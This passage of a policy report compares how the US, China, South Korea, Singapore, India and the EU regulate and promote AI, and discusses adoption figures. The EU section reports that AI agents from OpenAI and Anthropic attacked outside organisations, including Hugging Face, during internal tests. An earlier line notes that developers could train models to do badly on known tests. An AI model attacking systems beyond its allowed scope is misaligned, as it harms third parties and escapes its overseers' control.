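On 26 June, while Fable was offline and GPT-5.6 was restricted, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the technology policy group Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the executive order had created a licensing system that was voluntary in name only. Heath (2026) had already warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump was relying on broad presidential discretion to avoid ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish a proposal, take comments and can be challenged in court.

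The executive order doesn't create a licence, but its clear disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that one section. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other law, and Trump left that untouched. Few companies will feel free to refuse the voluntary review when they know the same government can shut down their main product in an evening.

In some ways this is worse for a company than needing a licence. A licensing office normally publishes what it requires, gives a written decision and has to justify taking a licence away. Anthropic got a letter that gave no reasons and then negotiated privately, so the next company can learn very little from its case.

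The government also had a serious security argument. Officials feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence services could misuse the models, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as protection for critical infrastructure. If officials learned that a released model could help criminals black out a city, they would need to act without waiting for a public consultation. They also have a reason to keep the exact tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them.

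De Mooy and many other critics of the process accept that the government should review such models, but they object to the secrecy of the criteria. On secrecy, they have the better argument. For decades, the United States has published the technical limits above which encryption and computer hardware need export approval, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

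A public threshold is harder to write for AI than for hardware. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes a section on CAISI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training computation, which a company can calculate in advance. But developers can make a model much more capable after its main training with little extra computation, so a dangerous model could stay under the limit. The NSA's approach of measuring capability targets the danger more directly, though companies will find it harder to predict whether a model will be covered. It seems sensible to do as De Mooy suggests and use a public number to decide which models to examine and capability tests to judge how dangerous they are.

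Other proposals concern who should decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. It recommends bringing in assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. This would take extra time, but it would give outside experts a chance to catch the NSA's mistakes.

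An analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes giving CAISI the lead instead. The Commerce Department could then restrict a model already in use only after a written CAISI finding. Congress would receive the evidence within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Under these rules, officials could still have acted quickly in June, but they would have had to write down what they thought Fable could do that older models couldn't. CAISI would need a much bigger budget. Companies might also share less with CAISI once its findings could lead to a shutdown, so the analysis recommends that review thresholds not depend on information companies volunteer.

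Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and transparent procedures. Congress hasn't passed one.

### What the states require

Three states have passed binding laws of their own, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315,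 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. All three laws rely on disclosure or audits rather than government testing before release.

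## How do China, South Korea, Singapore and India combine promotion with control?

All four governments promote generative AI, but they differ mostly in how much of their control is binding. China makes companies file public chatbots with the internet regulator before launch, and South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026. Singapore and India rely mainly on voluntary guidance and existing laws. None of the four lets its AI safety institute stop a product.

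### China's adoption targets

China calls its adoption policy "AI Plus". The State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, sent it to every province and ministry in August 2025, with instructions to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, welfare, government and international cooperation. Under the policy, agents should take on dangerous jobs and jobs that employers can't fill, and universities should consider giving students credit for work on open-source AI. The government is to help by buying AI products, supplying computing power and data, and setting up pilot bases where industries can try out applications.

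The policy also calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The official text applies these targets to devices and agents, including AI phones, connected cars and wearables, though IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* describes them as targets for AI in key sectors. The text doesn't define "penetration rate", so an official could claim success if 70% of new phones had an AI assistant, even if most owners never opened it.

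Generative AI use in China has grown very fast. Zhang (2026), in *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025*, cites official figures that put it at 42.8% of the population in December 2025, up from 17.6% a year earlier. It passed 700 million people and 50% of the population in the first half of 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Потребителите на генеративна изкуствена интелигентност в Китай надхвърлят 700 милиона души*. The Japanese government's 2024 survey result for China looks far too high by comparison.

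Use by firms is harder to judge. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, from the state-run newspaper Global Times, puts AI adoption among larger manufacturers at over 30% but doesn't define adoption. Ministries also plan to select 1,000 benchmark manufacturers, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, CSET's English translation of their plan. This could help if other factories can see what the chosen ones changed and what it cost.

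National targets can also push local officials into wasting money. In October 2026 the Communist Party and the cabinet warned them against "blind investment" and promised to hold them responsible for major losses, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. Yet the AI Plus policy had included a call for more tolerance of trial and error. Provincial officials now have to spread AI quickly without backing an expensive failure, and may well choose projects that look good over ones they might learn from.

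### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, have applied since August 2023. They cover services that offer AI-generated text, images, sound or video to the public in China, but not research or systems that a company uses only internally. A steel mill can therefore use a model to plan its maintenance without filing anything. This exemption largely explains how China can push AI into industry while tightly controlling what the public sees.

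The Chinese government softened the measures before adopting them. The draft required a security assessment for every public service (Library of Congress, 2023). The final version requires one only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that could shape what people think or help them organise. The phrase is broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

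Filing works roughly like this:

1. The company assesses the safety of its service, or hires somebody to do it. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, an earlier guide from the national cybersecurity standards committee, told companies to submit the results with their filing.
2. The local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, examines the application and can test the service. The national office also reviews it.
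3. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's details and the company can launch.
4. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model goes through a simpler registration with the local office. The app must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

A new national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it will struggle to convince the regulator that its service is safe. In two of the standard's tests, as summarised by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, a model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of 300 legitimate ones. The second limit prevents developers from passing by making the model refuse anything that sounds political.

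The standard covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets. It also covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, so the filing system is partly censorship. Most of these risks concern the content of a chatbot's answers, so a model could pass the question tests and still be very good at finding weaknesses in a hospital's computer system.

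Many services have launched in China despite the filing requirement. The Cyberspace Administration of China accepted 133 in September and October 2026, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That brought the total to 1,245, plus 955 registered apps. The notice doesn't report rejections or waiting times, so we can't tell how many companies gave up or made their products blander to be accepted.

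### Labels, penalties and a missing AI law

Since September 2025, Chinese companies have also had to put two labels on AI-generated content. One must be visible or audible, such as a line of text on an image. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the company whose service generated the content. Online platforms must check the metadata for this label and warn users when a post appears to be AI-generated. This should catch a lot of careless sharing, but a determined fraudster can crop out the visible label and strip the metadata.

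Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that the regulator can take down services that haven't completed filing, and that app stores must check that a service has filed before listing it. AI companions that imitate people must undergo a further security assessment once they reach a certain size, such as a million registered users. Some penalties are criminal. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reports that a Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one of them for four years, over an app that produced obscene content with AI, and that they appealed.

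China revised its Cybersecurity Law to include AI from January 2026, but it still had no single national AI law in early November, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026). The National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) records that the State Council promised in May to speed up work on one. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency that coordinates AI Plus, repeated the promise on 3 November.

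Wang also described safety standards that would cover a model from development to use, and said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and trials for particular industries, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. The plan has no published date, but if the government carries it out, China's rules will cover much more than chatbots' public output.

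### A network in place of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presented itself abroad in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing bodies, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that its Chinese name literally means "network". Its hub is Tsinghua University in Beijing, where it has its address and telephone number and where many of its leading staff work.

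A network was an inexpensive way to bring together people who already knew the subject, and it gives foreign institutes a point of contact. But the CAC, not the association, decides whether a chatbot passes review. A Tsinghua researcher who found that a model could help with a cyberattack would have to persuade the regulator or the planning agency to act. Officials may listen because Tsinghua is one of the country's most prestigious universities, but outsiders can't see how often they follow such advice.

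### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea put promotion and control into one law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 together with a decree that fills in the details. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes it as combining support for the AI industry with basic duties on safety, transparency and user protection. The government hopes the law will help the country become one of the world's top three AI powers.

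South Korean officials called their country's AI legislation the world's first comprehensive set of AI laws, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). The EU adopted its AI Act earlier but is applying it in stages, so South Korea was second to pass such a law and first to bring one fully into force. Yoo (2026) instead ranks the EU first in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*.

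The main duties depend on the kind of AI:

- Companies that offer generative AI have to tell users about it and label what it produces.
- High-impact AI is used where mistakes could seriously harm people's lives, safety or rights, as in healthcare, nuclear safety, hiring and lending. Companies have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure that a person oversees the system.
- The largest models, which the law calls high-performance AI, need safety measures throughout their life. Developers have to identify and reduce risks, and monitor incidents.

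The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the last two categories can overlap. A hospital assistant built on a very large model could be subject to both sets of duties. According to AlgeriaTech, the threshold for high-performance AI is 10²⁶ operations of training computation. This is the same threshold as in the draft American bill, and it has the same weakness.

Start-ups complained that the law was too vague. A company often has to judge for itself whether its product counts as high-impact, though it can ask the science ministry. For example, a small firm that sells software for summarising job applications might reasonably think its product is not high-impact if the summaries only save recruiters some reading. The product probably is high-impact if recruiters reject people based on the summaries, but the firm may not know how its customers use them.

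The Act has extraterritorial reach, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), and some overseas providers need a representative in South Korea. But the fines are small. AlgeriaTech puts the maximum at 30 million won (around $20,000) per violation, which could hurt a start-up with five employees but would hardly affect a large American developer.

### What the grace period suspends

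The science ministry has also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Sources disagree about what else it has suspended. AlgeriaTech reports that only fines are paused and that inspections and orders continue as normal. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, says the pause also covers investigations and corrective orders, and Yoo also reports that it covers investigations. Shin & Kim and Yoo are more reliable on this point. The law still gives the ministry these powers, and Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* predicts that it will use them in exceptional circumstances.

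The pause could end as early as 22 January 2027. Meanwhile, the ministry opened a support desk for companies and planned to start a task force in February 2026 to look for improvements to the Act. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) calls this approach "minimal enforcement" because the ministry puts industrial growth ahead of punishment.

A pause makes sense because companies didn't have the final decree until the last moment and needed time to work out what it required. But for a year or more, the regulator mostly won't investigate when a high-impact system treats someone unfairly, even though the law protects that person. We also can't learn much from 2026 about whether the Act slows adoption, since companies haven't yet faced full enforcement.

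### Korean models and the Korean institute

South Korea promotes AI development more directly than most countries. In 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by companies including LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to develop general-purpose Korean models. It offered them computing power and data, and planned to drop the weaker teams after regular evaluations. The ministry reportedly removed Naver for using foreign components, which shows that it was willing to put independence ahead of getting a good model as quickly as possible.

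That is a reasonable test if the aim is AI sovereignty. But a Korean shopkeeper who wants help with accounts has little reason to care who made a chatbot's components, and may prefer an American one that works better. Like Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, the programme is mainly industrial policy. It will help adoption if the models are cheaper or better at Korean.

South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research agency. The AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis, which UK AISI lacks, so a new minister would find it harder to close quietly. The institute researches risks, develops tests and works with institutes abroad, while the ministry keeps the power to investigate and fine companies.

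Its host has engineers and computers that a new office would have taken years to assemble. But the host also develops AI technology, and the ministry that oversees the Act runs the national model programme. If an evaluation found a serious flaw in a subsidised model, the institute would be reporting it to the officials who had funded that model. South Korea would do well to publish the institute's results on these models, good or bad.

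### Singapore's voluntary rules for agents

Singapore launched its first National AI Strategy in 2019 and a second in December 2023. The second included a plan to more than triple the number of AI practitioners, to 15,000, and the government then set aside more than S$1 billion for AI over five years. If Ding's argument about the supply of engineers is right, the number of practitioners is a better target than the number of chatbot users.

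Singapore's government has published a series of voluntary guides alongside the strategy, listed in Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched the newest guide, which covers AI agents, at Davos on 22 January 2026, the day South Korea's law took effect. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry, MDDI, called it the first of its kind.

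Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) describes its four parts, which are easiest to understand with an example. Take a travel company that wants an agent to rebook cancelled flights:

- It should assess and limit the risks before it starts. The agent might get access to bookings but not to passport scans, and have a spending limit.
- People should be meaningfully accountable. A named manager could have to approve any refund above a certain sum.
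- Technical controls should back this up. The company would test the agent on old cancellations, watch what it does after launch and keep a way to stop it.
- Users need enough information to act responsibly. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent and how to reach a person.

No one will fine the company for skipping these steps. But Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that the company remains legally responsible for what its agent does, even if it bought the agent from someone else. If the agent sends 300 families to the wrong airport, the company can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Following the framework would make such a mistake less likely and might help the company show that it had taken reasonable care.

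The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, updated it on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Few parliaments could revise an AI law in four months. But careful companies are the most likely to read a voluntary guide, and Singapore has no equivalent way to reach the others until something goes wrong.

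Singapore passes binding rules for narrow problems. A 2024 law bans deepfakes of candidates during elections, for example, and data protection law applies to AI as it does to other software.

Singapore's AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which studied how to make digital systems trustworthy before it took on the role. The university does research and evaluation, while the development authority writes guidance and runs practical schemes, including a pilot that matched companies with outside testers. This keeps the researchers at some distance from the officials who promote AI. They probably lose little influence as a result, because Singapore is small and the same people meet often.

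### India's subsidised computing and existing laws

India's main promotion programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees, or $1.2 billion, over five years. It pays for shared computing, datasets, training, start-ups and Indian models. By late 2025 it offered about 38,000 advanced processors at subsidised rates averaging less than a dollar an hour.

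Cheap processors help people who build AI more than people who use it. But building and using AI are more closely linked in India than usual, because the country has 22 officially recognised languages and foreign models handle some of them badly. A farmer who speaks only Maithili can't adopt an assistant that doesn't understand it. The Mission would be easier to assess if the government reported how many people use the products it supports rather than how many processors it has bought.

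India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. The guidelines cover infrastructure, training, regulation, risk, accountability and institutions, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reports that Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, summed them up at the launch as "Do No Harm". The two slogans can easily conflict, for example when a bank wants to let an AI agent approve small loans and finds encouragement in the first but a reason to wait in the second.

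The guidelines combine voluntary measures with what officials call a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal protections into the technology. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) describes them as a framework to advance the Mission, so here too the government treats control as part of promotion. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the focus was on using existing laws, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India’s AI Governance Guidelines*. Laws on fraud, consumer protection and personal data can deal with many AI harms, but they fit less well when several companies were involved in a failure and the victim can't find out which one caused it.

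The preference for voluntary measures didn't last long for deepfakes. In February 2026 the same ministry amended its binding rules for online platforms, which must now ensure that realistic AI-generated media is labelled and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post.

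The Indian government announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the Mission. The institute works through a network of universities and research bodies, which take on projects such as detecting deepfakes, measuring bias and protecting privacy. India's Press Information Bureau presents it as one of three new institutions, alongside a governance group and an expert committee on technology and policy. The government set out this structure shortly before it hosted a global AI summit in February 2026.

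Spreading the work across universities suits India because it has so many languages, and a team in Chennai can check how a model treats Tamil speakers better than an office in Delhi can. This arrangement is less suited to emergencies. If a new model proved dangerously good at hacking, separate university projects would struggle to give ministers one answer by the end of the week.

### Why "pro-innovation" and "cautious" are not two camps

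A company that wanted to launch the same public chatbot in all four countries would face quite different rules:

| Country | Before launch | Labels on AI content | If it breaks the AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | File the service, or register an app built on a filed model | Required, visible and hidden | Removal from the market, fines or prosecution |
| South Korea | No general filing; check which duties apply | Required | Fines of up to 30 million won, suspended until at least January 2027 |
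| Singapore | No general filing | No general duty | No general AI penalty; ordinary law applies |
| India | No general filing | Required for realistic media on platforms | Platforms can lose protection from liability |

China has the most ambitious adoption targets of the four countries and the strictest controls before launch. The share of its people using generative AI more than doubled in 2025, while its filing system was fully in force. Mass adoption is evidently possible under binding rules, though the rules may still have slowed it. China is also an unusual case, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer ChatGPT or Claude there, so Chinese chatbots face little competition from them at home. If a filing in Beijing delays a company by three months, its Chinese rivals face the same kind of delay.

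South Korea's law doesn't fit the usual division either. A minister can accurately present it abroad as the country's answer to the EU's AI Act and at home as industrial policy. A government without an AI law may still intervene in what companies do. The United States, which calls its approach pro-innovation, used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market in an evening.

Governments differ in what they control and whether they enforce the rules. China mostly controls what AI tells the public, and people have gone to prison for breaking its rules. South Korea's rules cover more of the AI used in hospitals and hiring, but their effect depends on what the ministry does when the grace period ends.

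## How does the European Union's more cautious approach work, and does caution slow adoption?

The European Union has one binding AI law for its 27 members, the AI Act, and an office in Brussels that can investigate the companies behind the largest models. It also spends public money to speed up adoption. People in the EU use generative AI less than people in some countries with lighter rules. But use is almost three times as high in Denmark as in Romania, which has the same law, and the Act's heaviest duties don't start until December 2027. The rules are therefore unlikely to be the main thing slowing adoption, though European law has delayed some products and made extra work for small firms.

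### Four levels of risk

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates most AI according to what people use it for. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* describes four levels of risk, with stricter rules at each step up:

| Level | Example | Rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour | Ban | February 2025 |
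| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Testing, transparency and human supervision | 2 December 2027 |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Users must know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No duties | None |

The same model can fall under different risk levels depending on how it is used. A company that uses a chatbot to draft its newsletter has almost no obligations under the Act, but if it uses the same model to decide which applicants get an interview, it is running a high-risk system. Most of what office workers do with generative AI is closer to drafting a newsletter, so the strictest rules affect only a small part of adoption.

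The rules for limited risk are the ones ordinary users will notice. Since August 2026, companies have had to label deepfakes, as the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) explains. They also have to label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it. AI-generated content must also carry a hidden mark that software can read, much like the second label China requires.

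### Duties on the models themselves

Developers of general-purpose models have duties whatever their customers do with the models. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four:

- Keep technical documentation, including how the company trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
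- Publish a summary of the material used for training.

The duty to inform other companies helps adoption directly. A small firm that sells appointment software to clinics can't judge whether its product is safe if it knows nothing about the limits of the model it uses. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its inner workings public, are exempt from the first two duties.

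That exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher. Like the limit in the draft American bill, the EU's threshold can miss models that improve after their main training. The Commission can therefore also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

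Developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that developers of very capable models must also have outside experts test them and must monitor the models after release.

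The law doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is only for developers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers aren't on the list.

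A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the law and find another way to prove that it does. Signing mostly saves a company from devising and defending its own method. In 2026, EU lawmakers noted that codes like this have "limited legal effect" and don't make regulators presume that a signatory complies.

### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for a year nobody could enforce them. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that the Commission got the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines on 2 August 2026. It acts through its AI Office, which can go through these steps:

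1. The office asks a developer for documents and explanations. It can fine a company that gives false or misleading answers.
2. If the answers aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it demand access to the model and even to source code.
3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
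4. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Even the smaller figure is several hundred times the maximum fine in South Korea.

A developer doesn't need the EU AI Office's approval to release a model. In that respect the EU is less cautious than China, where developers must file a public chatbot with regulators before releasing it.

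The AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), national authorities handle most AI products, while the office covers products made by the same company as their underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office therefore oversees ChatGPT, while French authorities oversee a French start-up's tutoring app built on an OpenAI model. Both the office and national authorities can now enforce the bans and the transparency rules, but not yet the high-risk duties.

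The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.) More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The office asked some about security, outside testing and monitoring, and pressed others that hadn't published a summary of their training material.

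The summer's break-ins by AI agents were a harder test of the EU's approach. In July OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. ECO reports that two models had created more than 700 agents, which worked together on the attack. Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during its own testing. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She believes the companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing.

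The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though officially it is still assessing their replies. The case would be awkward because the AI Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. The Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of that research. If it loses that argument, the law will have a large gap inside the companies that build AI, where the UK AISI directors saw the greatest danger.

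Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit days before its enforcement powers took effect. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a campaign group, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a related complaint that researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament made in an open letter in November. The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check claims about computing power and test results.

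### What the Digital Omnibus postponed and added

The EU changed the AI Act before most of it had started. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved several dates:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
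| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Hidden marks on AI content, for products already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A supervised trial scheme in every member country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Lawmakers gave the embarrassing but reasonable explanation that the technical standards companies needed to follow weren't ready, and that many countries hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the law. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For example, a company that sells hiring software would have had to meet requirements for accuracy and human supervision before anyone had written down what counts as enough.

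The delay also leaves people, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty system, without the law's protection for another 16 months. The transition rules also reward companies for launching early. If a high-risk system is lawfully on sale before the new deadline, the company can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption will probably matter little for software that developers update every few weeks, but it could matter a lot for a machine that a hospital keeps for ten years.

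Other changes permanently reduce what the law requires. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. Smaller firms can use a simpler quality management system. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software which only makes a machine more convenient doesn't become high-risk. They moved industrial machinery mostly under its own product law.

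But the Omnibus also made the law stricter in places. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the ban's starting date as 2 December 2026. The ban covers products made for this purpose, and also general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them to make such images and the company hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. When the Commission opened an investigation in January into manipulated sexual images from Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the platform X, it had to rely on a different law.

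The amendment also strengthened the AI Office. When it inspects a company over AI products it supervises, the Office can now enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Omnibus was therefore only partly deregulatory. It gave users of AI and makers of ordinary products more time and less paperwork, but companies that sell products built on their own frontier models now face a more powerful regulator.

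### The AI Continent and Apply AI plans

In April 2025 the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which covers computing power, data, skills, adoption and simpler rules. It includes a network of "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that give start-ups and researchers access to chips and help using them, and up to five much larger "gigafactories" for training frontier models. The Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion in public and private investment, including €20 billion for the gigafactories. Private investors will have to supply most of the total.

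The Apply AI Strategy followed in October 2025 and is closer to what this report means by adoption. In it, the Commission asks organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, an approach it calls "AI first". The strategy covers public services and industries such as health care, energy and manufacturing. Existing regional advice centres are to become places where small firms can try AI before buying anything. The Commission put about €1 billion towards the strategy, which is less than €40 for each of the EU's more than 25 million businesses. The British package of June 2026 provides a similar amount per business.

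The EU aims for 75% of firms to use AI, cloud computing or data analytics by 2030, whereas Japan dropped its use target from its plan. A firm can count towards the EU target without using any AI, so the target is easier to meet than it looks.

Work on adoption continued through 2026. Uuk reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe has been special envoy for industrial AI since June and is preparing a blueprint for an industrial AI strategy, and that an Apply AI summit took place on 17 November. The AI Office both enforces the AI Act and supports adoption, as it can run its own supervised trials, with priority for small firms. If its staff are already stretched by investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, a start-up that wants help with its trial may have to wait.

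### Counting the users

Comparisons of generative AI use between countries depend on who collected the data. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) puts the official EU figure at about a third of people in 2025. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), statistical offices asked around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months. This is a good survey, but few countries outside Europe ask the same question.

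Microsoft publishes estimates of AI adoption for most of the world, based on data from its own products and adjusted for differences such as internet access. Because the method is the same everywhere, the ranking of countries is more useful than the exact percentages. The estimates are probably least informative for China, where people mostly use Chinese services.

| Place | Share of people using generative AI | Source of the figure |
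|---|---|---|
| EU | 32.7%, 2025 | Eurostat survey; any use in three months |
| China | Over 50%, first half of 2026 | Official count of users |
| Japan | 55%, February 2026 | Online consumer survey |
| Japan | 22.5%, early 2026 | Microsoft estimate |
| United States | 68.8%, 2024 | Japanese government survey; anyone who had ever tried it |
| United States | About 28%, late 2025 | Microsoft estimate |
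| Singapore | About 61%, late 2025 | Microsoft estimate |
| Britain | About 39%, late 2025 | Microsoft estimate |
| South Korea | About 31%, late 2025 | Microsoft estimate |

The two American figures differ by 40 points, which is more than the difference between most countries. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 counts as a user in the Japanese government's survey but not in Eurostat's. Online surveys also tend to produce higher figures. Europe can therefore appear behind or ahead depending on which figures are compared.

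In Microsoft's figures, AI use in France was about 44% in late 2025, well above the level in the United States, which had no general AI law. Singapore, which had voluntary guidance, was far ahead of both. The ranking shows no obvious link between strict rules and low use.

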